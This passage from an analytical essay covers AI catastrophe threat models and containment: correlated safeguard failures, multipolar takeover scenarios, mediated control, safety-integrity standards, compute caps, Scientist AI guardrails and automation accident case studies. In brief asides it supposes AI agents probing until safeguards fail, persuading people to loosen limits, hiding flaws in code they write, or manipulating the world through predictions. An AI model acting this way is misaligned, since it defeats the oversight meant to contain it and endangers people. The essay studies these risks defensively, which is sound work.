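0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million.

But all three may rely on the same kidney figure. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and separate failures add less than one in a million. All three then fail together in about one in a thousand dangerous orders, a thousand times as often as before.

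A fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would keep the risk at about one in a thousand. If all the failures were independent, a fourth safeguard would reduce the risk to one in a hundred million. Reducing the proportion of failures that come from the shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the risk to about one in ten thousand. Asking a different laboratory to repeat the kidney test may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another program that reads the first laboratory's result.

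Adding AI checkers to AI systems makes shared faults likely, because two copies of a model have the same faults, and different models may have some in common. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that when agents are too similar and too closely linked, bad patterns can spread faster among them. Similarity would give a fault more places to appear, and links would carry it further. *Looking Forward* (2025) recommends building redundancy into every layer of an AI system to isolate faults, but this works only to the extent that the spare components don't share the fault.

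### What the calculations leave out

The cascade model treats all systems and links as identical. Real networks have hubs, such as a cloud provider or a national laboratory database, whose failure affects far more systems than average. They also have natural breaks that stop failures from spreading, so the model can overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it. The value of q also changes during a cascade. Kasirzadeh cites work on failures that overload other components, which makes the next failure more likely. Repair crews reduce that likelihood. The model also counts failures without measuring harm, so it treats a failed printer the same as a failed reactor.

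The safeguard calculation assumes that the 1% never changes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how an organisation can break a safety rule without disaster and gradually come to see the breach as normal, even if nobody decides that the risk is worth taking. A pharmacist who has never seen the other two checks fail may well stop reading the orders closely, and the 1% becomes 5% without anyone recording the change.

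Both calculations also start from parts that fail, so they leave out the accidents Leveson describes, in which every part worked. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that accidents come from a combination of contributing factors, whereas the cascade model assumes a chain. Both calculations also treat failures as random, but an attacker, or an AI agent that keeps trying until something works, would look for the case that all three safeguards miss. An estimate of one in a thousand could be far too optimistic against such an adversary.

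### From catastrophe to permanent loss

Neither calculation says anything about recovery, and premise 4 needs a reason to think that the survivors of a worldwide cascade would not rebuild.

In what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system can reach almost everything, each resource it gains makes the next easier to get, and nothing counteracts its growth. In an accumulative catastrophe, each AI system damages only a few sectors, but the damage in one sector worsens the damage in others.

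She illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers exploit household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

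Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect that a collapse would be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic. She does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. The scenario therefore supports the claim that AI could be an existential risk factor more than it supports premise 4.

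Encapsulation would help protect power grids, since controls with few outside connections are harder to attack and a failure in one well-separated region need not spread to the others. It would do little about surveillance. A face-recognition program used by one police force, with fixed inputs and a human operator, can destroy public trust while working as intended. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, encapsulation would have to contain a superintelligence or keep anyone from building one, and restricting hospital software does neither.

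Other harmful processes do not depend on any particular system. Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares them to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In his main story, companies automate their management to avoid falling behind competitors that do. Firms that are mostly automated begin to trade with one another and eventually need no people. By the time humanity realises that the firms' aims conflict with its survival, it depends on them too heavily to stop them, and they use up the land, water and air that people need. The outcome is the same in another version, in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do.

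Critch argues that shutting down or correcting one AI system or company may not stop such a process, because competitors would take its place. A firm that kept its software encapsulated would lose business to one that didn't. Encapsulation could still work if everyone had to adopt it, but its success would then depend mostly on the rule that binds competitors. He also suspects that tight coupling reinforces itself, because people often fix problems in a tightly coupled system by coupling it further.

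Critch tells a shorter story about two countries that each use AI to watch for an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, one malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In the other, people make the final decision, but they have public instructions to retaliate against any perceived attack. The faulty system falsely reports one, and the war still kills everyone. Human oversight fails here because the people have no independent evidence and no real choice. Stories like these show that a route to catastrophe is conceivable, but Critch does not estimate how likely they are, and the economic story assumes that companies could defend their factories against governments.

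Some dangers may be ones that nobody has thought of. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) uses Nassim Taleb's term "black swan", meaning an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, for disasters that would come from the widespread use of unsafe AI. Kolt expects such events partly because AI systems can gain new abilities suddenly, and he doubts that markets will prevent them. Encapsulation suits this problem fairly well, because keeping a program inside one hospital limits the damage even from a fault that nobody imagined. It offers less protection against the gradual manipulation of values and politics that also worries him, since a chatbot could contribute to that with access only to its users. His examples of past black swans are the 2008 recession, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. None was existential, so the concept supports premises 1 and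 3 better than premise 4.

An AI system may also contribute to an existential catastrophe without any agency of its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI becomes an existential danger when it combines advanced capability, the ability to plan and an understanding of how power works, but people can supply the last two. An intelligence agency could use a highly capable but passive system to break into foreign networks, manipulate opinion and remove its rivals, with officials making every strategic decision. If this led to permanent rule by a few people, it would be an existential catastrophe.

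This is the most awkward case for the tool argument, because the system could fully meet the definition of a tool. Limits on its connections and copies might slow its owners down or make theft harder, but the owners can remove those limits whenever they like. Controlling the owners through courts, elections or treaties would help more.

### Could safety measures make the failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that some safety work increases the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her means that she falls from higher up. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

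1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument partly as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a seemingly absurd conclusion, but they think the obvious replies do not refute it.

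They sort these into three groups. Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it does not. Even if protection and danger grew at the same pace, chance fluctuations would eventually make the danger exceed the protection.

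Holists consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist will certainly destroy a town and a city, and we can save only a village that he plans to attack before them. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but we should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that AI disasters are fixed in advance in this way. Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious failure or that AI's benefits will outweigh its harms. Cappelen and colleagues think that people would learn too slowly and that betting on the benefits is dangerous.

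Mitigators accept that a failure will come and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues put containment in this group. They object that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that it may postpone the failure until the system is more powerful. Mitigation could also increase the expected damage without changing the average date of failure, by making that date more variable. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 units.

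They also limit their claim. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or putting names on medicines in hospitals, because these measures don't obviously make anything more dangerous later. They concede that fixing handles to the rock face could be a great idea, since handles make a fall less likely and the climber can grab them on the way down.

A firm limit on scope is a clearer exception to the argument than handles are. It is like forbidding the climber to go above four feet. A dosing program that stays in one hospital might run for twenty years before its first serious failure, but the damage would still be limited to that hospital, and the program might never have 10,000 patients it could harm. Premise 2 assumes that later failures are worse, but they need not be worse when the scope is fixed. Smaller failures also still happen early, so staff can learn from them with little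 harm done.

Limiting where an algorithm is used contains its failures only while the limit stays in place. A good record over twenty years could persuade a health ministry to connect every hospital, which would remove the limit. A closed test environment has a similar weakness if it can contain weak models but not strong ones, because its first failure will then involve a strong one. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI which seems safe may attract money and speed up dangerous work elsewhere, and no limit on a single program can prevent that. A hospital can at least decide in advance what evidence would justify using an algorithm more widely, and give someone the authority to narrow its use again.

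## Designs for keeping AI contained

A limit on an algorithm's scope helps only while it lasts, so a containment design has to build the limit into something hard to change. Candidates include the form of the program, a separate safety device, a ban on certain uses, a cap on computing power and a way of training AI that gives it no goals. Each restricts some of the four dimensions (task, connections, copies and authority) and leaves others unrestricted.

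### A model that writes the controller

Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants make their staff follow checklists because people get tired, forget steps and misjudge risks. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, points out that large language models are also unreliable, since they choose each word partly at random from a range of likely ones and sometimes state falsehoods confidently. He finds it paradoxical to give these models the same processes in which people must follow strict rules because they are fallible.

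Rivelli proposes "mediated control" instead. A language model, perhaps far more capable than today's, designs a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. People decide whether to use the algorithm, and ordinary computers run it. He describes these steps in general terms, but a hypothetical power grid can illustrate them.

European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. Suppose that old relays in the substations black out whole districts at 49 Hz to save the rest of the grid. The grid company wants a controller that acts sooner and more selectively. Its engineers ask the model for an algorithm that keeps the frequency above 49 Hz after the loss of any one station and never disconnects a hospital.

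The program the model designed reads the frequency every half second. If the reading is 49.5 Hz or lower, the program picks enough factories and homes to disconnect, and the breakers take another half second to open. Rivelli wants such code split into modules that people can test separately, with comments that explain what each module does for the whole system and why the model designed it that way.

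Testers then run each module alone, the modules together, and finally the complete program in simulations with broken sensors and hostile inputs. For the most critical modules, Rivelli recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Suppose the engineers assume that the frequency never falls faster than 0.4 Hz per second. In the worst case, one reading is just above 49.5 Hz, the next is 49.3 Hz, and the frequency has reached 49.1 Hz by the time the breakers open. If the disconnection stops the fall, the grid stays above 49 Hz and the proof is complete.

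Rivelli would leave the decision to use an algorithm to political institutions, such as elected bodies or even a referendum. Voters can decide whether factories should lose power before homes, but they can't check the proof, so they have to trust the engineers' account of what it covers.

Staff keep monitoring the program once it is running, because even simple deterministic rules can behave in ways nobody can predict without running them. The program works for several years, while wind and solar farms replace many of the old power stations, whose heavy spinning turbines used to slow any fall in frequency. One evening a station fails and the frequency falls at 0.8 Hz per second. In the worst case it now drops from 49.5 to 48.7 Hz before the breakers open, so the old relays act first and black out whole districts, including two hospitals.

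The program ran as its designers intended. Their proof covered falls in frequency of up to 0.4 Hz per second, and nobody had specified what should happen in a faster one. Because the program is deterministic, it will make the same mistake every time, in every region that uses it, but engineers can also reproduce the failure and correct it.

Rivelli's premise that probabilistic systems should not control critical processes confuses randomness with unpredictability. Rivelli himself says that a language model is deterministic at the lowest level, and an operator can largely remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word. The model would then give the same answer each time, even when that answer is wrong. The larger problem is that nobody can foresee how a language model will respond to unfamiliar inputs. A short rule-based program is usually much easier to predict,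 but a deterministic program with millions of lines may not be. A sounder premise would be that no system should control a critical process unless people can put a limit on the harm it might do. This would rule out some deterministic programs and allow some learned ones.

Rivelli concedes that fixed rules may never capture processes such as climate change or the world economy, that an algorithm may become too intricate for people to understand, and that operators may return to neural networks for practical reasons. For such cases, he suggests hybrids with a deterministic core and learned modules that work within set limits. He also suggests that experts who can't follow the code ask the language model to explain it. But this check relies on the same system that wrote the code, so a misunderstanding in the design could easily reappear in the explanation.

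He also admits that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced model that deceives people. He would train the model mainly on science and engineering, partly so that it learns less about manipulation. This might help, but the model would still learn the engineering skills needed to hide a flaw in grid software.

Under mediated control, people must approve the model's designs before anyone uses them, which limits the model's authority. This control does much less to limit how widely an approved algorithm runs, and Rivelli hopes that such algorithms will govern critical social and economic processes. Where computers can't do the whole job, he wants people to follow the procedure as strictly as a computer would, but then they could no longer respond when the problem itself has changed.

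### Protection that does not rely on the controller

The relays cut off two hospitals, but they kept the rest of the grid running. Engineers call such a device an independent protection system. It has its own sensors, logic and switches, and its only function is to bring the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The relays take no data from the controller, so a mistake in the controller's program can't corrupt their readings.

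IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how rarely it fails dangerously. Some functions, like the relays, act only when something goes wrong, which the standard defines as no more than once a year. For functions that work frequently or all the time, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

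| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10^-5 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-9 |

A company may not claim that its controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it builds the controller to the standard as well. If relays at SIL 3 fail at most once in every thousand times they are needed, the controller and relays should fail together about once in 11,000 years, provided their failures are independent.

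The same arithmetic could justify letting a neural network run a grid without proving anything about the network itself, provided the relays could handle its worst mistakes. But those mistakes would still have to be rare. If the relays had to prevent a disaster every week and failed one time in a thousand, a disaster would happen about every 20 years.

However, some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, can't be shut down safely. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design for such cases. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, thoroughly verified controller as a backup. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software has a fallback based on the control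 rules of the older 747.

The complex controller in this design could also be a neural network. Engineers would need to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and the physical model that determines when recovery is still possible. But the physical model could contain the same mistake as the grid engineers' proof. A monitor designed for a fall of 0.4 Hz per second will switch too late when the frequency falls twice as fast. A wider safety margin would protect against this, but the monitor would then interrupt the better-performing complex controller more often.

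It is hard to show that any software meets the strictest targets. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 4, one failure in 100 million hours, T is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in 1993 that nobody could establish such rates for software by testing. Running 100,000 copies at once would shorten the test to four months, but if those copies controlled real grids, the evidence would come only after the mass deployment it was meant to justify. Simulated grids would avoid that problem but would test only the situations someone had included in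 the simulation.

For software, the standard therefore relies heavily on engineers following a process of written requirements, reviews, and records that link each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Much of this doesn't work for learned systems. A neural network consists of numbers rather than written rules, so reviewers can't find the lines that fulfil a requirement. A long record of successful tests is evidence of safety only if future inputs resemble past ones, and engineers have to start the record again after retraining. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 or above. For now, a learned system is easier to justify as a controller that a simpler safety device can override than as the safety device itself.

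Aguirre asks for similar evidence about AI. He defines a guarantee as the probability of an event together with a reason to believe that probability. He hopes that AI-powered proof software will eventually supply the reason, even for AI systems themselves, although such proofs currently work only for short programs and simple properties. Better proof software would not have saved the hospitals, because the change that invalidated the proof was in the grid, not the code.

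### Uses to refuse

Stix and colleagues first ask whether AI should be used in a setting at all, which engineering standards mostly take as given. In their framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions, a context is high-stakes if a malfunction can reasonably be expected to do severe harm and if features such as complexity or a lack of time to respond make it likely to set off a rapid cascade. The risk depends on the system's task as well as the institution using it. A program that only transcribes a military archive presents a very different risk from one that helps select targets.

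The grid company could apply the test the same way. An operator has hours to question a strange result from a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand. But a controller that disconnects customers within a second meets both conditions, because the operator has no time to question its decisions and its errors can affect a whole region.

Stix and colleagues suggest critical infrastructure, the military and AI research and development as high-stakes environments. The evidence for the list is thin. They support each of the first two with two hypothetical scenarios, and include AI research largely because of concern that automated research could accelerate out of control. But the test is more useful than the list, because a company can apply it without accepting any of these scenarios.

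Under this proposal, calling a context high-stakes does not ban AI from it. Analysts would look for possible cascades in every context and repeat the review regularly. The proposal would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

For everything else, they would limit what a system can reach and what it may do there. If the forecasting program shared a network with the grid's breakers, only its permissions would keep it from operating them. Removing the connection would be safer because nobody could then give the program access by mistake.

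Stix and colleagues intend the framework for today and the near future. They expect people to see more drawbacks to tight limits as AI becomes more useful. They also expect that advanced systems might get around the limits or persuade people to loosen them.

### Limits on what anyone may build

Aguirre wants to limit the systems themselves, wherever people use them. His rules depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) are strong in a system. A system strong in none of them would need no approval. One strong in a single property might need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use.

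If a system were strong in two, the developer would have to register it before training, show that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level, and let independent auditors test it. If it were strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need, among other things, an off switch that nobody could remove.

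A neural network that ran a power grid would be strong in autonomy and intelligence but not in generality. Aguirre would allow it if the operator could show that the risk was low enough, while Rivelli would prefer a deterministic program. The number of copies doesn't affect the tier, so a controller would start from the same requirements whether it ran one grid or every grid in Europe. The safety case would have to account for the difference in scale.

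As a backstop, Aguirre proposes capping computing power at 10^27 arithmetic operations in training and 10^20 per second in use. Anything above either cap would stay prohibited until countries agreed to lift it. When he proposed the training cap in March 2025, no model had been trained with that much computation. He chose computing power because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies make the necessary chips.

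Computation is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as software improves. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied to the most capable systems, performance that first took 10^27 operations would take about 10^25 five years later, because 2.5^5 is roughly 98. The cap would have to fall about a hundredfold to keep excluding the same systems.

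Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, examine a proposal to fit each AI chip with a second, tamper-resistant processor that reports what the chip does and can enforce rules. They calculate that if someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. A single doctored device would have a 99.9% chance of escaping detection. They note that a forbidden training run would require many such devices, but that a few might be enough to break rules about how people use a model. Such enforcement therefore suits Aguirre's cap on training better than it suits limits on what an AI system may do in a hospital or a control room.

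The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledges that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

### Knowledge without an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed an alternative to the single all-purpose agent. He called it Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or testing a program, with limited time and resources. Together, the services could eventually do anything that a superintelligent agent could. They could also develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any one system rewriting itself. People could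 have one service propose a design and others criticise it, then decide what to do.

Drexler's model limits each service's task but not the number of services or the connections between them, so it allows the interactive complexity that Perrow warned about. People stay in charge if they assign each task, but a planning service that assigns tasks to the others for months at a time exercises much of the authority that the model was supposed to withhold from any single system.

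Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to remove a system's goals rather than limit what it knows. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that produces theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help scientists choose experiments, check AI agents' actions before they take effect, and help researchers build superintelligence more safely. Aguirre, by contrast, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until developers can guarantee its safety.

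Leaving out a goal is hard because predictions can influence the world. Suppose a company rewards a system whenever its forecasts of power shortages come true. If a forecast makes people rush to charge their batteries, it may cause the shortage it predicts, and the training will have rewarded manipulation. Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on real-world effects. They would also ask some questions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the incentive to manipulate, but it makes the answer less useful if people will read the forecast and react to it.

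Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. But any real system will fall short of that solution, so its safety depends on what kind of errors remain.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, addresses this problem with a design for an AI predictor. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, summarises the argument in a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Developers would train the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. They would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. To do serious harm, the system would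 then have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training would push it to do that.

The paper concludes that, under stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. This conclusion depends on those conditions, and engineers can't check whether a real system meets them until they have built one. An honest predictor could also do harm by giving a malicious user a correct answer. LawZero's design therefore includes a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky, and uses separate code, which people can audit, for actions such as using tools.

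As of September 2026, the system was still under development. That month, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio thinks a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which is why the amount of computing power matters. If he is right, successful tests on small models will be weak evidence that the system can guard against the most capable agents.

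A guardrail also needs a threshold. Suppose it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident. An agent that takes a million actions a day, each just below the threshold, would cause about one accident a day on average. The threshold would therefore have to apply to the total risk over time.

### When someone joins the tools together

Critics of tool AI object that useful tools can be combined into an agent. For example, a short program can repeatedly ask a language model that only answers questions for the next step towards a goal, send the answer to another tool and report the result back to the model. The combined system is an agent, even though no single part of it pursues a goal over time. Drexler's services, or a Scientist AI that answers questions about plans, could be used in the same way.

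Aguirre's rules partly anticipate this. They treat a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. A general model that needs only a short program to become an agent would therefore count as autonomous before anyone connected it. The cap on computing power applies to everything that contributes to an output, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting an agent into fifty services. But an agent well below the cap could still do a great deal of damage if it had access to a power grid.

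The danger also depends on which tools are connected. Connecting the dosing program to the grid's forecasting program does not create anything like an agent, because neither can plan. A general model that can plan and instruct the other tools is usually what turns a collection of them into an agent. The objection therefore applies most strongly to proposals that keep such a model and rely on it being passive, and much less to narrow programs.

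The operator of a safety-critical installation can control what gets connected to it. A grid company can't stop anyone from building an agent at home, but it can refuse to let one operate its breakers. The operator has to enforce encapsulation at the installation, because the maker of a tool can't control what later users attach to it. Rivelli counts the ability to rearrange tested modules as an advantage of modular code, but the operator has to test each new combination. IEC 61508 similarly applies its failure targets to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the switch.

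The recombination objection shows that building only tools would not be enough to keep the world free of agents. It is a weaker objection to the claim that hospitals and power grids should use encapsulated tools, although their operators have to assume that someone else's agent may try to break in. Such an agent would have very few ways to interfere with old relays that measure the frequency themselves and have no network connection.

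## What past failures of automated systems show

Accident inquiries offer a check on such designs because investigators can often establish what a program could do, what limits people had put on it, how far the harm spread and what ended it. Five failures between 1983 and 2024 are documented well enough to compare on these points. A sixth case, an automatic system that has saved pilots' lives, counts against the usual argument for human control.

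### A person between the alarm and the response

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. The program could raise an alarm but not launch anything. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the bunker that night, had to decide whether the warnings were genuine.

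Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. This explanation is partly guesswork, though it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the following year, when it began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle.

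Petrov expected any American attack to be massive and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew the system's weaknesses. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software, which had entered service before it was fully ready. Ground-based radar, a separate source of evidence, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. A reviewer judging a learned system's warning would probably have less to go on. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions.

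Whether Petrov prevented a war is less clear. The Arms Control Association reports that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since its officers seem to have phoned him for more information. At least three levels of command stood above his bunker. Soviet forces also planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating, so even a warning everyone believed would probably have led only to preparations until warheads exploded on Soviet soil. Officials later investigated Petrov's conduct, and he thought they wanted a scapegoat for equipment the military had rushed into service. Officers who heard about this had a reason to hesitate before overruling the computer.

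American computers had produced a larger false alarm four years earlier. On 9 November 1979, missile crews under the Great Plains strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch, as Forden and colleagues describe. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow entered the live warning system. According to the Arms Control Association, the president's national security adviser heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was a minute from calling the president to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. Defence Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

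### No limit on the last step

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of code that it had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out how the failure developed:

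1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one of the router's functions but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete. Nobody retested the function.
3. In July 2012, Knight prepared new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician installed it on seven servers and missed the eighth.
4. On 1 August, orders arrived with the switch set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which no longer knew when to stop.

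In about 45 minutes, Knight's order router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order. Another part of the software detected that the orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

Knight had checks on orders before they reached the router, but far too few on orders leaving it. One account had a $2 million limit, but staff had never connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times that limit. Human oversight was no better, because the monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to know them by heart, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, the system had also sent 97 e-mails mentioning the fault to staff, who generally did not read messages of that type.

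The technicians then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so the technicians kept looking for the cause while the orders continued.

Knight eventually stopped the orders, and most of the damage stayed within the firm. Other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

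Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem without asking what else might send out mistaken orders. An automatic cap on its total exposure would have reduced the loss in August 2012 even if nobody had foreseen the fault. This is good evidence for encapsulation, at least where money is at stake, because setting such a cap only requires deciding how much the firm can afford to lose.

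### Pauses that helped and pauses that hurt

A limit can also come from outside the firm. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5–6% within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, traced this "Flash Crash" partly to one large sale. A mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

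This rule limited the speed of the sale, but the limit rose as the trouble grew. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and then passed them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Few people wanted to buy, but the algorithm responded to the high trading volume by selling faster. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The same company had previously needed more than five hours to sell that many with a mixture of manual and automated trading.

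At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the selling algorithm kept running for several more minutes. The exchange did not need to find the program responsible or switch it off. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

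Other pauses made the crisis in individual stocks worse. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to do this, but when many stopped at once, some shares had few buyers left. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

This is a problem for premise 5, because a limit that protects one firm can harm the system around it. If many safeguards respond to the same signal in the same way, they can cause a common-cause failure. Regulators responded with a coordinated limit that required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Market-wide halts already existed, but the crash had not been deep enough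 to trigger them.

### A narrow program with too much authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) in the flight software of Boeing's 737 MAX had the single task of pushing the aircraft's nose down to counter a tendency to pitch up. It could do this without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

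On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots tried to counter it until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

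Pilots could disable MCAS with two switches that cut power to the part of the tail it moved. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same problem, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned what had worked. The Ethiopian pilots did cut the power, according to that country's investigators, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. An off switch is of limited use if people can no longer recover the machine.

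The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that some Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that presenting it as new would have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the 2013 plan appears in Boeing's records. Human oversight of MCAS was weak partly because Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short.

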